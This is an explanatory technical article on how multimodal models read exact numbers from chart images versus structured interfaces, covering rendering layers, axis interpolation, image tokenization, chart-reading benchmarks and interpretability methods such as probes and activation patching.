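# Reading exact values from charts and canvases: pixels versus structured interfaces for multimodal models

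## How a chart becomes pixels, and how a value is read back from them

A multimodal model, often called a vision-language model (VLM) in papers, is a language model that also takes images as input. Such models can describe a chart, name its trend and answer questions about it. Value reading is the narrower task of stating the number that a mark in the chart represents when that number does not appear beside it. People do this by eye or with a ruler. Scientists who need numbers from published figures call it plot digitization, and they have had software to help with it for years.

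Reading values from charts matters more now that models also work as agents, which repeatedly observe, choose an action and observe the result. Many agents observe through screenshots. To get last March's sales from a dashboard, such an agent has to read the figure off a picture, even though the program that drew the picture had it in memory to several decimal places. The alternative is a structured interface, which is any machine-readable route to an application's data or state, such as a data file or an API (a set of commands through which one program makes requests of another). How much an agent gains from using one depends on how drawing changes a number and how hard that change is to undo.

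### Four layers of one chart

An invented bar chart on a web page shows the share of households that compost their kitchen waste in each of six districts of a town. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 percent over 400 pixels, and the bar for one district, Northgate, represents 62.37 percent. *VACP* (Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for making interactive charts usable by AI agents, distinguishes four layers of knowledge in such a chart, with some information lost at each step from the first to the last: the designer's knowledge, the specification, the page's element tree and the pixels.

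The designer knows the most, including that the shares come from a postal survey, that Northgate sent back only forty replies, and that the town council wants the chart in order to decide where to put collection bins. Stähle and colleagues call this semantic knowledge. It is the first information to be lost, because it has no fixed format, developers who record it mostly do so in free text such as code comments, and applications do not normally expose it. A reader could not learn the number of replies from the bar, however precisely they measured it.

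The next stage is the chart specification, the machine-readable description from which software draws the chart. In Vega-Lite, a widely used chart language, a short structured text pairs the name Northgate with the number 62.37, assigns districts to the horizontal axis and shares to bar length, and fixes the colors. Plotly and ECharts, two popular charting libraries, work similarly. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pixels* that these specifications hold the exact data and axis ranges that a picture only approximates. A specification also declares interactions, such as filtering one chart by dragging a box across another. But it can also point to a data file stored elsewhere and specify averages, in which case the software computes the number behind a bar only when it runs. A specification also does not normally state where on the screen a bar will end or whether one label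 will cover another.

The browser then builds the DOM, its tree of page elements, which an agent can read as text. In a favorable case, the Northgate bar is a rectangle in that tree with a height of 249.48 pixels, and anyone who knows the axis scale can multiply by 0.25 to recover the value, 62.37. Stähle and colleagues say this layer provides exact numbers, precise mark positions, and accessibility tags that describe how the chart encodes its data. This is true only when the charting software writes that information into the page, and plenty of charting software does not.

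The last step turns the chart into pixels. The bar now fills 249 rows and, where the browser smooths edges, tints about half of one more. A reader who counts 249 rows gets 62.25 percent, and one who counts 250 gets 62.5. That loss of precision is small. The bigger loss is that only position now connects the bar to the word "Northgate" underneath it. Anything that appears only when the mouse hovers over the bar is also gone. But pixels show clusters, gaps and outliers at a glance, and they are available for every application with a screen, whereas not every application has a specification.

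### Canvas and SVG

A developer can draw a chart with SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) or on a canvas, and this choice determines whether the DOM holds anything useful. SVG makes each bar, line or dot a separate element in the page's tree, while a canvas is a single element containing a grid of pixels that a script paints.

A canvas works in immediate mode. When a script gives a command to fill a rectangle, the browser colors the pixels and keeps no record of the rectangle as an object. An O'Reilly guide notes that the canvas has no DOM and no display list of what a script has drawn on it. MDN's *&lt;canvas&gt;*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes the element as "just a bitmap". The HTML standard, in WHATWG's *The canvas element*, lists graphs among the uses of a canvas and requires page authors to provide substitute content with it. One way to do this is to build a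 hidden element by hand for every drawn object and keep it in step with the picture. Without such content, an agent that reads the DOM of the composting chart finds only one element with a width and a height.

SVG can have the opposite problem of exposing too many elements. A chart with six bars adds only six rectangles to the tree, but a scatter plot drawn with D3, a JavaScript library for custom charts, can add thousands of path elements. Stähle and colleagues describe these as anonymous because each has a shape and a position but no name. The text can be too long for a language model to take in at once, and trimming it tends to remove the parts that explain the rest. An agent reading a value from such a tree has exact coordinates, but it still has to find the axis, work out its scale and learn from a separate legend what each color means.

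The same chart can be drawn as SVG or on a canvas. Apache ECharts' *Render with SVG or Canvas* explains that the library supports both, uses canvas by default, and recommends it above roughly 1,000 data points because it handles large numbers of elements better. The densest charts, which are also the hardest to read by eye, are therefore the most likely to leave no data in the DOM. ECharts draws the canvas from a specification that stays in the page's memory while the chart is live, but an agent limited to screenshots and the DOM cannot reach it unless a developer provides access.

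### From the end of a bar to a number

Suppose an agent has only the picture of a chart and must find what share of Northgate's households compost. It first has to find the right bar. If each district has one bar, the agent finds "Northgate" on the horizontal axis and looks straight up. If each district has several bars, say one for each year, it also needs the legend. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) describes the steps for grouped bars: the legend and the category label identify the bar, the top of the bar gives a height, and the axis converts that height into a number. For the last step, the agent needs two ticks with known values and has to interpolate between them.

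Matching a label, a legend entry or a number to the mark it belongs to is called binding, and it can fail even when every other step works. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) isolates binding with contour plots, whose lines join points of equal value, like the height lines on a hiking map. Two lines in each plot carried a printed value. The researchers kept each value on its own line and changed only which value was nearer to the point in question. On a question with two possible answers, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 99% of the time when the nearer value belonged to the correct line and 59% of the time when it belonged to the other one. In most of the models tested, the drop remained on plots where the model had transcribed both values correctly, so misread digits do not explain it. The plots were also legible, since two of the researchers answered correctly 107 times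 out of 108 in a blind check. Contour plots differ considerably from bar charts, but the same change in label placement also lowered accuracy on scatter plots with named groups, in all seven models given that test.

Once the reader has the right mark, the rest is arithmetic. Let p be the pixel position of the mark's end, p₁ and p₂ the positions of two ticks, and v₁ and v₂ the values printed at those ticks. On a linear axis the value is

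v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

For Northgate, the tick for 60 is 240 pixels above the baseline, the tick for 80 is at 320, and the bar ends at about 249.5. The formula gives 60 + 20 × 9.5/80, or roughly 62.4.

Reading a value from a chart reverses the drawing step. The *Linear scales* page of the D3 library's documentation gives the drawing rule as y = mx + b, where x is the data value and y is the position in pixels. In its example, an axis from 10 to 130 covers 960 pixels, so each unit takes 8 pixels and the value 50 lands on pixel 320. D3 also has a function that uses the exact m and b to turn 320 back into 50, so a program can tell which value lies under the mouse. A reader of the picture has to estimate m and b from the ticks, so misplacing a tick distorts the result as much as misplacing the bar.

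Logarithmic axes need another formula. According to D3's *Logarithmic scales*, the position is now y = m log(x) + b, which means that equal distances on the axis stand for equal ratios between values. Solving for the value gives

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^((p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁))

On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 represents 316, but the linear formula would give 550. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on figures from biology preprints in *PlotGround*. Among the wrong answers they inspected, a frequent error was misreading values between the labeled ticks of a logarithmic axis, even though the models generally recognized that the axis was logarithmic. In one case a model answered 300 where the true value was 252.59, about 19% too high. On an axis with 200 pixels for each tenfold step, the true point would be 80 pixels above the tick for 100, and the model's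 answer 15 pixels higher. Applying the linear formula to the correct position would have given 462, so the model's mistake looks more like misjudging the position or choosing a round number than using the wrong formula.

Models also erred toward round numbers on linear axes. One figure had a horizontal bar with a true value of 4.99 on an axis labeled from 0 to 4. The bar ran past the last gridline, yet eight of sixteen models answered exactly 4. Zhang and colleagues consider such answers consistent with a model that reports the nearest tick instead of interpolating.

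### How much error a pixel makes

Tests of value reading usually accept an answer if its relative error, the gap between the answer and the true value divided by the true value, is at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues score their models at ±5%, as earlier chart benchmarks did, and again at ±2%. Measured in pixels, this rule is not equally strict for all values.

On the composting chart, 400 pixels cover 100 units, so one pixel is 0.25 units. At a true value of 80, a 5% tolerance allows an error of 4 units, or 16 pixels. At a true value of 5, it allows only 0.25 units, or one pixel. On a logarithmic axis, one pixel is the same percentage change everywhere. If the same 400 pixels run from 1 to 100, each tenfold step gets 200 pixels, so moving up one pixel multiplies the value by the 200th root of 10, an increase of about 1.2%.

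| True value | Linear axis, ±5% | Linear axis, ±2% | Logarithmic axis, ±5% | Logarithmic axis, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 pixels | 6.4 pixels | about 4 pixels | about 1.7 pixels |
| 20 | 4 pixels | 1.6 pixels | about 4 pixels | about 1.7 pixels |
| 5 | 1 pixel | 0.4 pixels | about 4 pixels | about 1.7 pixels |

The two axes are equally demanding at a value of about 22. Above that the linear axis is more forgiving, and below it the logarithmic one is. So a model's score depends partly on where the test's values happen to fall: a test full of tall bars is a lenient test, whatever its stated tolerance. (At a true value of zero the rule breaks down altogether, since it would divide by zero.)

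The choice of tolerance can also change which system scores higher. *PlotPick* (2026) compares current multimodal models with DePlot, an older model that turns a picture of a chart into a table, at tolerances of 1, 2, 5 and 10%. On one set of charts, ChartX, eight of the nine multimodal models beat DePlot at every tolerance. On another, PlotQA, every multimodal model's accuracy fell more than DePlot's as the tolerance tightened, and how the two strongest compared with DePlot depended on the 5% threshold, which the researchers had chosen after seeing results. Among the values that both kinds of system read to within 5%, DePlot's tended to be closer. A reading that is correct within 5% is still approximate, and may not be accurate enough for someone who plans to compute a ratio or fit a curve from the extracted numbers.

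### What the model receives in place of pixels

All of this arithmetic requires individual pixels, which the language model inside a multimodal model never sees. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts shared by the three models it covers. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. An adapter converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. The language model then produces the answer. In some designs, the image vectors are placed in the prompt next to the words, and in others, the language model accesses them through separate layers. Each vector that represents one small square of the image is called an image token.

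In both models that Niu and colleagues examined, each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which is large for a chart. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-7B divides an image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels into a grid of 96 by 96 cells, then merges neighboring cells into 48 by 48 tokens. InternVL3.5-8B turns an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 16 by 16 tokens. On the composting chart, 28 pixels span 7 units of the axis, and on the logarithmic version they span a factor of 1.38.

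If a token recorded only that a bar ends somewhere inside its square, the best guess would be the middle, which could be off by as much as 3.5 units. That error would be within a 5% tolerance at a value of 80, but it could exceed the tolerance at any value below 70 and would make a reading of 5 useless. Accurate reading therefore requires the encoding to preserve the edge's position within the square. A vector has room for that information, but training determines whether the vector holds it. In an encouraging result from Niu and colleagues, both models read about 97% of the bars in a set of synthetic charts to the exact integer. InternVL3.5 did so with 16 rows of tokens per image, so each row spanned at least 3.75 units on a chart whose axis reached 60. However, the charts were easy, with no gridlines or decoration and a tick every 5 or 10 units. Bars that end at a tick are easier to encode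 than bars that end between two.

Commercial models use squares of similar size. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives 28 by 28 pixels per token, and OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for the recent models that work this way. Google instead sets a number of tokens per image. Its *Media resolution* gives a default of about 1,120 for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. If those tokens shared a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels evenly, each would cover a square about 43 pixels wide, or nearly 11 units on the composting chart's axis.

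Models often receive a shrunken image rather than the full-size one assumed above. Every token adds expense and computing time, so developers cap the number per image and shrink any image that exceeds the cap. According to Anthropic, newer Claude models receive a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot from a 4K monitor at 2,576 by 1,449, and the others receive it at 1,456 by 819. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail for GPT-6 Astra. The "high" setting shrinks an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 1,600 by 1,600, "low" shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512, and "original" leaves it unchanged. If the composting chart's axis took up 400 pixels before shrinking, it would end up as follows.

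| Image and setting | Axis length after shrinking | One pixel | One token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 28-pixel tokens | 400 pixels | 0.25 units | 7 units |
| 4K screenshot, newer Claude models | 268 pixels | 0.37 units | 10.4 units |
| 4K screenshot, other Claude models | 152 pixels | 0.66 units | 18.5 units |
| 2,048-pixel square, GPT-6 Astra on "high" | 312 pixels | 0.32 units | 10.2 units |
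| 2,048-pixel square, GPT-6 Astra on "low" | 100 pixels | 1 unit | 32 units |

Shrinking an image blends neighboring pixels, so thin lines fade, tick labels blur, and two dots with a narrow gap between them can merge. Enlarging the image afterward does not restore the gap. The user may not notice, because by default Anthropic scales down oversized images without an error message, although it rejects oversized screenshots sent back by its computer-use tools. Research tests also shrink images. Zhang and colleagues capped the longer side of every figure at 1,600 pixels, and scientific figures usually have several panels. In a figure with four panels across, each panel gets at most 400 pixels of width, including its labels and margins.

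Experiments have to determine how much this reduces accuracy on charts, but on general visual questions the loss can be considerable. *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* (Pola), a test by a company that resells access to many models, found that GPT-5.5 fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on a benchmark of questions posed as images when the images were supplied at low detail instead of the default. The model also did 1.6 times as much reasoning at low detail, so the cheaper setting cost more per question. In their own guides, OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs whose lines differ in color or dash pattern and with tasks that need precise localization, and Anthropic calls its models' coordinates approximate, but neither company gives an error rate with its warning.

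### Three kinds of failure

Suppose someone asks a model how much higher Northgate's share is than Southgate's, which is 5 percent, and the model gives a wrong answer. The error may have at least three different causes.

The fact may not have been in the pixels, perhaps because a filter had hidden Southgate, its bar stood behind another, or its value appeared only on hovering. Better vision would not have helped the model. The agent would have had to hover, clear the filter, or read one of the layers underneath. Shrinking the screenshot can also remove a fact, since a two-pixel difference between bars may be present in the original but missing from the copy that reaches the encoder.

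A model can also fail to recover a fact that is in the pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues divide these failures into two kinds. In a perceptual failure, the vision encoder never represents the information. In an extraction failure, the information may be present in the encoder's vectors, but the language model does not use it. The two look identical from outside, and telling them apart takes measurements inside the model. Binding errors are also failures to recover the fact, as when a model reads 62 and 5 correctly but assigns them to the wrong districts.

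The third possibility is that the model read both values correctly but then misused them, by subtracting wrongly or answering a different question. A simple check is to supply the true values as text and ask again. If the answer is now right, the fault was probably in the reading; if it is still wrong, there is a problem in the reasoning. An accuracy score on final answers combines all three kinds of failure. Comparing an agent given a data file with one given a screenshot doesn't fully separate them either, because the file removes the first two problems at once, and the improvement by itself doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

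## Tests of value reading from still images

To test value reading, a researcher shows a model a picture of a chart, asks for one number and compares the answer with the true value. The true value is hard to know for published charts, which are often available only as pictures, without the underlying data. In most older tests, researchers knew the true values because they drew the charts from their own data, but charts produced by a script tend to be cleaner than published ones.

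### Figures from biology papers

Biology is a partial exception, because many biologists upload the data behind their figures along with the paper. Zhang and colleagues used such data to build PlotGround-1k, a set of 1,119 questions about figures in 1,066 papers, released in October 2026. They started with 37,635 papers posted in 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and kept the 10,540 that came with a spreadsheet or similar table. Claude Code, a coding agent, matched figures to tables, worked out which panels it could rebuild from a table with simple operations such as averages and ratios, and wrote questions about individual marks. It rejected any panel with exact values printed in its labels. One question asks for the height of a bar on an axis of food eaten, in grams, and the true answer from the table is 0.098525.

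Only 3,894 of the 22,541 panels the agent examined passed, and they were not a random sample. The agent chose the clearest target in each panel, preferring large marks with space around them. It also estimated each target's value from the figure and dropped the question if its estimate was off by 15% or more. Zhang and colleagues included this check to catch figures paired with the wrong table, but it would also remove marks that a current model misreads badly. Accuracy across all the figures in a typical biology paper is therefore probably lower than the scores below.

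The test covered sixteen models from nine developers. Each model received the whole figure, usually with several panels, plus one question, and had to answer from the image alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did best, with 87.5% of its answers within 5% of the true value and 73.8% within 2%. The table shows eight of the sixteen models. Its fourth column gives the share of each model's answers within ±5% that were also within ±2%.

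| Model | Within ±5% | Within ±2% | Share of the ±5% answers also within ±2% | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% | 84% | 1.0¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% | 83% | 0.1¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% | 81% | 0.4¢ |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% | 74% | 2.9¢ |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 78% | 2.7¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% | 74% | 4.2¢ |
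| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% | 61% | 8.4¢ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 28.6% | 17.0% | 59% | 0.3¢ |

Every model's accuracy fell by between 11.6 and 24.3 percentage points when the tolerance was tightened from ±5% to ±2%. If a model's errors were spread evenly across the ±5% band, only 40% of the answers in that band would also fall within ±2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 84%, so most of its accepted readings were well within the ±5% limit. It was off by more than 5% on one question in eight, about as often as it was off by between 2% and 5%. It seems to read most values carefully and make outright mistakes on a minority of questions, such as picking the wrong dot, rather than being imprecise throughout. The weaker models made more mistakes and were also less precise when they were roughly right.

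Generating more text did not reliably make answers more accurate. Kimi K3 generated about 5,500 tokens per question, most of them presumably reasoning, and scored 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.4% with about 105. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless to either one. But the result would make sense if the critical step happens early, because a model that misjudges where a bar ends will reason from the wrong height, however long it continues.

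Two error patterns described earlier are stopping at the nearest labeled tick and misjudging positions on logarithmic axes. For a bar at 4.99, only three of the sixteen models gave the correct answer of 5, while half answered 4. A model that always reports the nearest tick will still be right whenever a bar ends there. However, Zhang and colleagues picked their examples by hand and do not report how many errors each pattern explains.

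Across the full set of questions, each of the sixteen models did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots among the five most common chart types. A volcano plot has one dot per gene, placed by how much the gene's activity changed and how strong the statistical evidence is, and usually only a few of the dots are named. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is locating the named dot among many others, which makes it a binding problem. Scatter and volcano plots make up 39% of the questions, so the same models would probably have scored higher on a set with more bar charts.

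All these results also come from figures under the 1,600-pixel cap, so it is unknown how many wrong answers sharper images would have corrected.

### Charts from other professions

GPT-5.6 Sol also led a second test in 2026, Chartography, with a score of 45%. Most models scored between about 10% and 40%. Surge AI built the test from charts that professionals use at work. They include survival curves from medicine, candlestick charts of share prices, wind roses (circular plots of how often the wind blows from each direction) and Sankey diagrams, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow. Clinicians, engineers, scientists and finance professionals wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models lack a skill. But it has published the tasks and scripts, so outsiders can check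 them.

The same company points out that leading models score around 90% on CharXiv, an older test about charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.6 Sol's results cover nearly the whole range.

| Test | What counts as correct | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | Matching the reference answer | 92.1% |
| PlotGround-1k | Within ±5% | 87.5% |
| PlotGround-1k | Within ±2% | 73.8% |
| Chartography | Within a range set by an expert | 45% |

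Reasoning settings do not explain the spread. The model ran at its default setting on PlotGround and at its maximum on the other two.

Part of the explanation is that many older questions do not require value reading. CharXiv includes questions about a chart's basic elements, and some older tests print the answer in a label. In *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025, a different team from PlotGround's) measured how much printed numbers help. They drew the same small datasets, of at most five points each, with and without the numbers and gave models ten kinds of task. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, fell from 85.0% to 53.4% on bar charts when the numbers were removed, and from 75.1% to 41.2% on scatter plots. Newer models are far better than GPT-4o, but a test that prints its values still does not measure value reading.

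Familiarity with the type of chart also affected accuracy. GPT-4o scored 41.2% when position alone represented the values. Making the size of each mark follow the value too should have made the chart easier to read, but the score dropped to 24.4%, even though the prompt explained how to read it. GPT-4o scored 53.4% on ordinary bar charts, which represent a value by position, length and size together. It seems to have learned particular kinds of chart more than the general skill of reading marks. That would be a serious handicap on wind roses and Sankey diagrams, although the model tested is two years old.

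On Chartography, models sometimes failed because they overlooked marks. In one Sankey task, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. In other tasks, models followed the right curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or placed a location in the neighboring band of a contour map. Models got some of their lowest scores on three-dimensional surface plots. According to Surge AI, no model used the projected gridlines that make these plots readable for people.

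### Errors that add up

Many Chartography questions require several readings before any arithmetic. If a model gets each reading right 87.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets two readings both right 77% of the time, all of four 59% and all of six 45%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8% rate for the tighter tolerance, the figures are 54% for two readings and 40% for three. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misjudges an axis will misread every value on it, but the calculation shows how a model that reads single values well can still do poorly on questions that need several.

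*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested how well four models read values from 450 engineering plots in fifteen families, all of which a program drew from known parameters. Most plots call for several numbers, and each number has its own tolerance, based on how finely a person could read that axis. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83.1% of the final numbers right, and got all the final numbers for a plot right on 72.0% of plots. For GPT-4o, the figures were 57.0% and 32.4%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between accuracy on single numbers and on whole plots is still informative.

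Results varied widely by type of plot. All four models passed every time on the straight line of a resistor, where they had to find a resistance from voltage and current. On plots of band-pass filters, which let through only a band of frequencies, they got between 7% and 23% of the numbers right and never completed a plot. The width of the band is the difference between the two frequencies at which the curve lies 3 decibels below its peak. Suppose the true frequencies are 900 and 1,100 hertz, so the width is 200 hertz. A model that reads the lower one 2% too high and the upper one 2% too low gets 918 and 1,078 hertz, and a width of 160 hertz. That width is 20% too small, although both readings would pass PlotGround's stricter rule.

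Ravishankara also scored intermediate readings separately, to try to distinguish bad reading from bad arithmetic. GPT-4o did better on these readings (68.3%) than on the final numbers, which is consistent with reading values correctly and then making errors in the calculation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the intermediate readings (76.5%) than on the final numbers. A calculation isn't normally more accurate than its inputs, so the two sets of questions must differ in difficulty or in how strict their tolerances are. That makes GPT-4o's gap hard to interpret too.

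Grading on Chartography is sometimes much stricter than a 5% rule. One question asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The answer is 100.5 cm, and the experts accept anything from 100 to 101 cm. A 5% tolerance would allow about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, a range ten times as wide. On a contour map of wind speeds, by contrast, the experts might accept 140 to 150 miles per hour for an answer near 150. Surge AI argues that the right margin depends on grid density, line thickness and figure resolution, which seems a better principle than a uniform percentage. However, the overall score is hard to compare with anyone else's because the tolerance varies between questions.

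Some of the points models lost on Chartography have little to do with reading values. One task required models to size an apron of loose rock below an outlet pipe, for a flow smaller than any on the chart's curve for that pipe. Engineers in this case use the lowest plotted value. Most models extended the curve instead, and one made up an unrelated formula. Better value reading would not have helped, so Chartography's 45% understates how well models read values. PlotGround overstates it, because its pipeline picks the clearest mark in each panel, whereas Surge AI deliberately chose operations that models still find difficult.

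### The newest models

The 45% figure is out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, gives that model 73.4% on Chartography without tools. The page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.4%. A developer's comparison of its own product with competitors deserves some suspicion, but Surge AI, which made the test, reports similar scores. In late November, the leaderboard on its *DAYJOB* page had Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Neither list had a score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

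On Anthropic's figures, the score rose from 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, while on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it rose only from 65.6% to 74.2%. The way the model handles charts or images probably changed, not just its general ability. The scores alone don't show whether the cause was a better vision encoder, larger images, more training on charts or a different way of using reasoning time.

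None of these newer models was among the sixteen that PlotGround tested, so 87.5% is probably no longer the best score a model can get there. The newer models also still have room to improve on Chartography. Claude Fable 5.2 fails more than a quarter of its questions, on charts that people use for medical and engineering decisions.

Rising scores can also reflect familiarity with a test. Mercor, another data vendor, runs an extended version of CharXiv with questions that are not in the public set. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the extended version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% and 82.9%. The models may have seen the public charts in training, or the new questions may be harder, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. GPT-5.5, the older model, led by 2.5 points on the original but not on the extended version. Chartography's tasks are also public, and nobody has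 yet reported scores on a private version.

### Comparisons with people

A score of 73.8% within ±2% is hard to judge without knowing how accurately the figures can be read. Zhang and colleagues' checks on PlotGround before its release incidentally provide a comparison. Four reviewers read the value for each of the 1,205 candidate questions off the figure with WebPlotDigitizer, a program that converts positions to numbers once the user has marked the axes. Their readings were within 2% of the source data on 1,074 questions. They flagged the other 131 because of a larger gap, an ambiguous target or an illegible figure. A fifth reviewer then examined the flagged questions, and the final set kept 1,119 of the 1,205 candidates.

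The initial agreements thus make up about 96% of the final set, some 22 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored at the same tolerance. The comparison favors the reviewers, because they had software to do the interpolation and because questions on which they disagreed with the data were more likely to be removed. It shows that the published figures are precise enough for a careful procedure to recover values to within 2%, but not that an ordinary reader would do so on 96% of figures.

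The reviewers also found eight figures that did not match their own source data. In one, a bar that should have reached 8.28 ended at about 7.7. Zhang and colleagues left these figures out of the test but still gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, and all eight of its readings matched the figures rather than the source data. This small sample suggests that the model was reading the picture rather than recalling the data.

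In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill published an influential study of how accurately people read charts. Participants judged, for instance, what percentage one bar was of another, and they made smaller errors with bars than with pie slices. Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and other models of that period. They concluded that the models beat people on both bars and pies, but this conclusion does not hold up well once the units are checked.

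The study scores each answer by the formula

score = log₂(|answer − true value| + 1/8)

and averages the results, so lower is better. People in the original experiment averaged 1.035 on bars, which corresponds to an error of about 1.9 percentage points. The models averaged between −2.01 and −2.48, with mean errors from 0.06 to 0.28. If those were percentage points, the models would have detected differences far smaller than a pixel, because the images were only 100 pixels on a side. The far likelier explanation is that the models answered on a scale from 0 to 1, which the prompts apparently requested, while the human scores use a scale from 0 to 100. The models' errors then come to between 6 and 28 percentage points, several times larger than people's.

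On such a scale, where lower is better, any answer beats the human score of 1.035, even a random guess. The worst possible answer, 0 when the truth is 1, is off by 1 and scores log₂(1.125), or about 0.17.

A similar mismatch seems to affect another of the study's tests, in which the task was to say how many dots, up to ten, the researchers had added to a cloud. The human score for the smallest cloud would mean a typical error of about 16 dots, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of ten. One model, which Nguyen and colleagues had trained specifically for these tasks, was off by about 3.2 dots on average. If all numbers from one to ten were equally common, always answering "five" would give an average error of 2.5 dots.

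Comparisons within one group do not depend on the units. People's errors on pies were about twice those on bars, and most of the models also scored worse on pies, though Llama 3.2-Vision did slightly better on them. So 2024 models may have shared some of people's difficulties. These data cannot show whether current models read values better or worse than an unaided person.

### Sorting wrong answers by kind

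In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) read models' wrong answers one at a time to try to find out what had gone wrong, which a score doesn't show. They gave 53 multiple-choice questions about twelve types of chart to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, asking each question with the choices in five different orders. The questions came from a standard test of how well people read charts, with new data so that the models could not have memorized the answers. Of 1,060 answers, 309 were wrong. The researchers sorted these using an extended version of a scheme from an earlier study of 120 people.

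| Class of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Translation | Computing the difference between two values when the question is about a range |
| Visual perception | Giving 40 for a mark that is level with 50 on the axis |
| Visual reasoning | Reading A as 79 and B as 60, then concluding that A is smaller |
| Coherence | Working out that A is greater than B, then choosing the answer that has B greater |

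Misread values are errors of visual perception, as are misread colors and attention to the wrong bar or point. For example, a model may find the right region on a shaded map but match its color to the 4–6% entry in the legend instead of the correct 6–8% entry. The models did well on simple charts but poorly on charts that depend on color or on segments within a bar. Duan and colleagues consider the translation and perception errors similar to those that the earlier study found in people, and regard reasoning and coherence errors as specific to machines.

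The coherence errors include sensitivity to the order of the answer choices, which better vision would not fix. In a pilot run with Claude on twenty questions, accuracy ranged from 67% to 79% when only that order changed. This is a good reason to prefer tests such as PlotGround, where the model has to produce a number.

The error classification is based on weaker evidence than the scores are. The researchers classified errors by asking each model for an explanation of up to five sentences and the coordinates of up to five places it had looked at. A model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the answer. The researchers also inferred some misread values from a model's conclusion when the model had not stated a wrong number. Someone else might have classified those answers as reasoning errors.

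Even a correct label does not identify the cause of an error. When a model answers 40 for a mark that is level with 50 on the axis, the error may come from perception or from extraction, and the model's explanation could be identical in both cases.

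## Experiments that trace where the value is lost inside a model

Researchers have to examine the vectors inside a model to tell a failure of perception from a failure of extraction. That requires the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, and most of those studied are small. Outsiders can test a commercial model only by changing the picture or the prompt and seeing how the answer changes.

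### Linear probes and activation patching

Suppose a researcher draws a thousand versions of the composting chart, each with a different height for Northgate's bar, and runs a model on all of them. The model processes its vectors in a series of steps called layers, and the researcher saves the vectors from one layer. A linear probe is a formula that predicts the bar's height from those saved numbers:

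predicted height = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the numbers in the vectors. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on some of the charts and tests the formula on the rest. If it predicts the height well on those remaining charts, that layer contains the height in a form that is easy to extract. To predict a category instead, such as which of eight columns holds a dot, the researcher fits one formula per category and picks the category whose formula gives the highest result.

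A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and a failed one may only mean that the information is in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Probes can also succeed through shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diagrams of colored nodes joined by arrows. Some of their early probes predicted the color of node A almost perfectly by outputting whatever color was in their patch of the image, without identifying node A. The researchers solved this by adding diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was that the node was missing.

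Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two charts that differ in one respect, say with Northgate at 60 in one and 80 in the other. During the run on the second chart, the researcher overwrites some vectors with the ones from the same place in the first run and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from 80 to 60, the copied vectors carry information that the answer depends on. For partial effects, Niu and colleagues use a restoration score:

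R = (M_patched − M_second) / (M_first − M_second)

M is the log probability the model assigns to the first chart's answer minus the log probability it assigns to the second's. If M is 8 on the first chart, −8 on the second and 4 after patching, R is 12/16, or 0.75.

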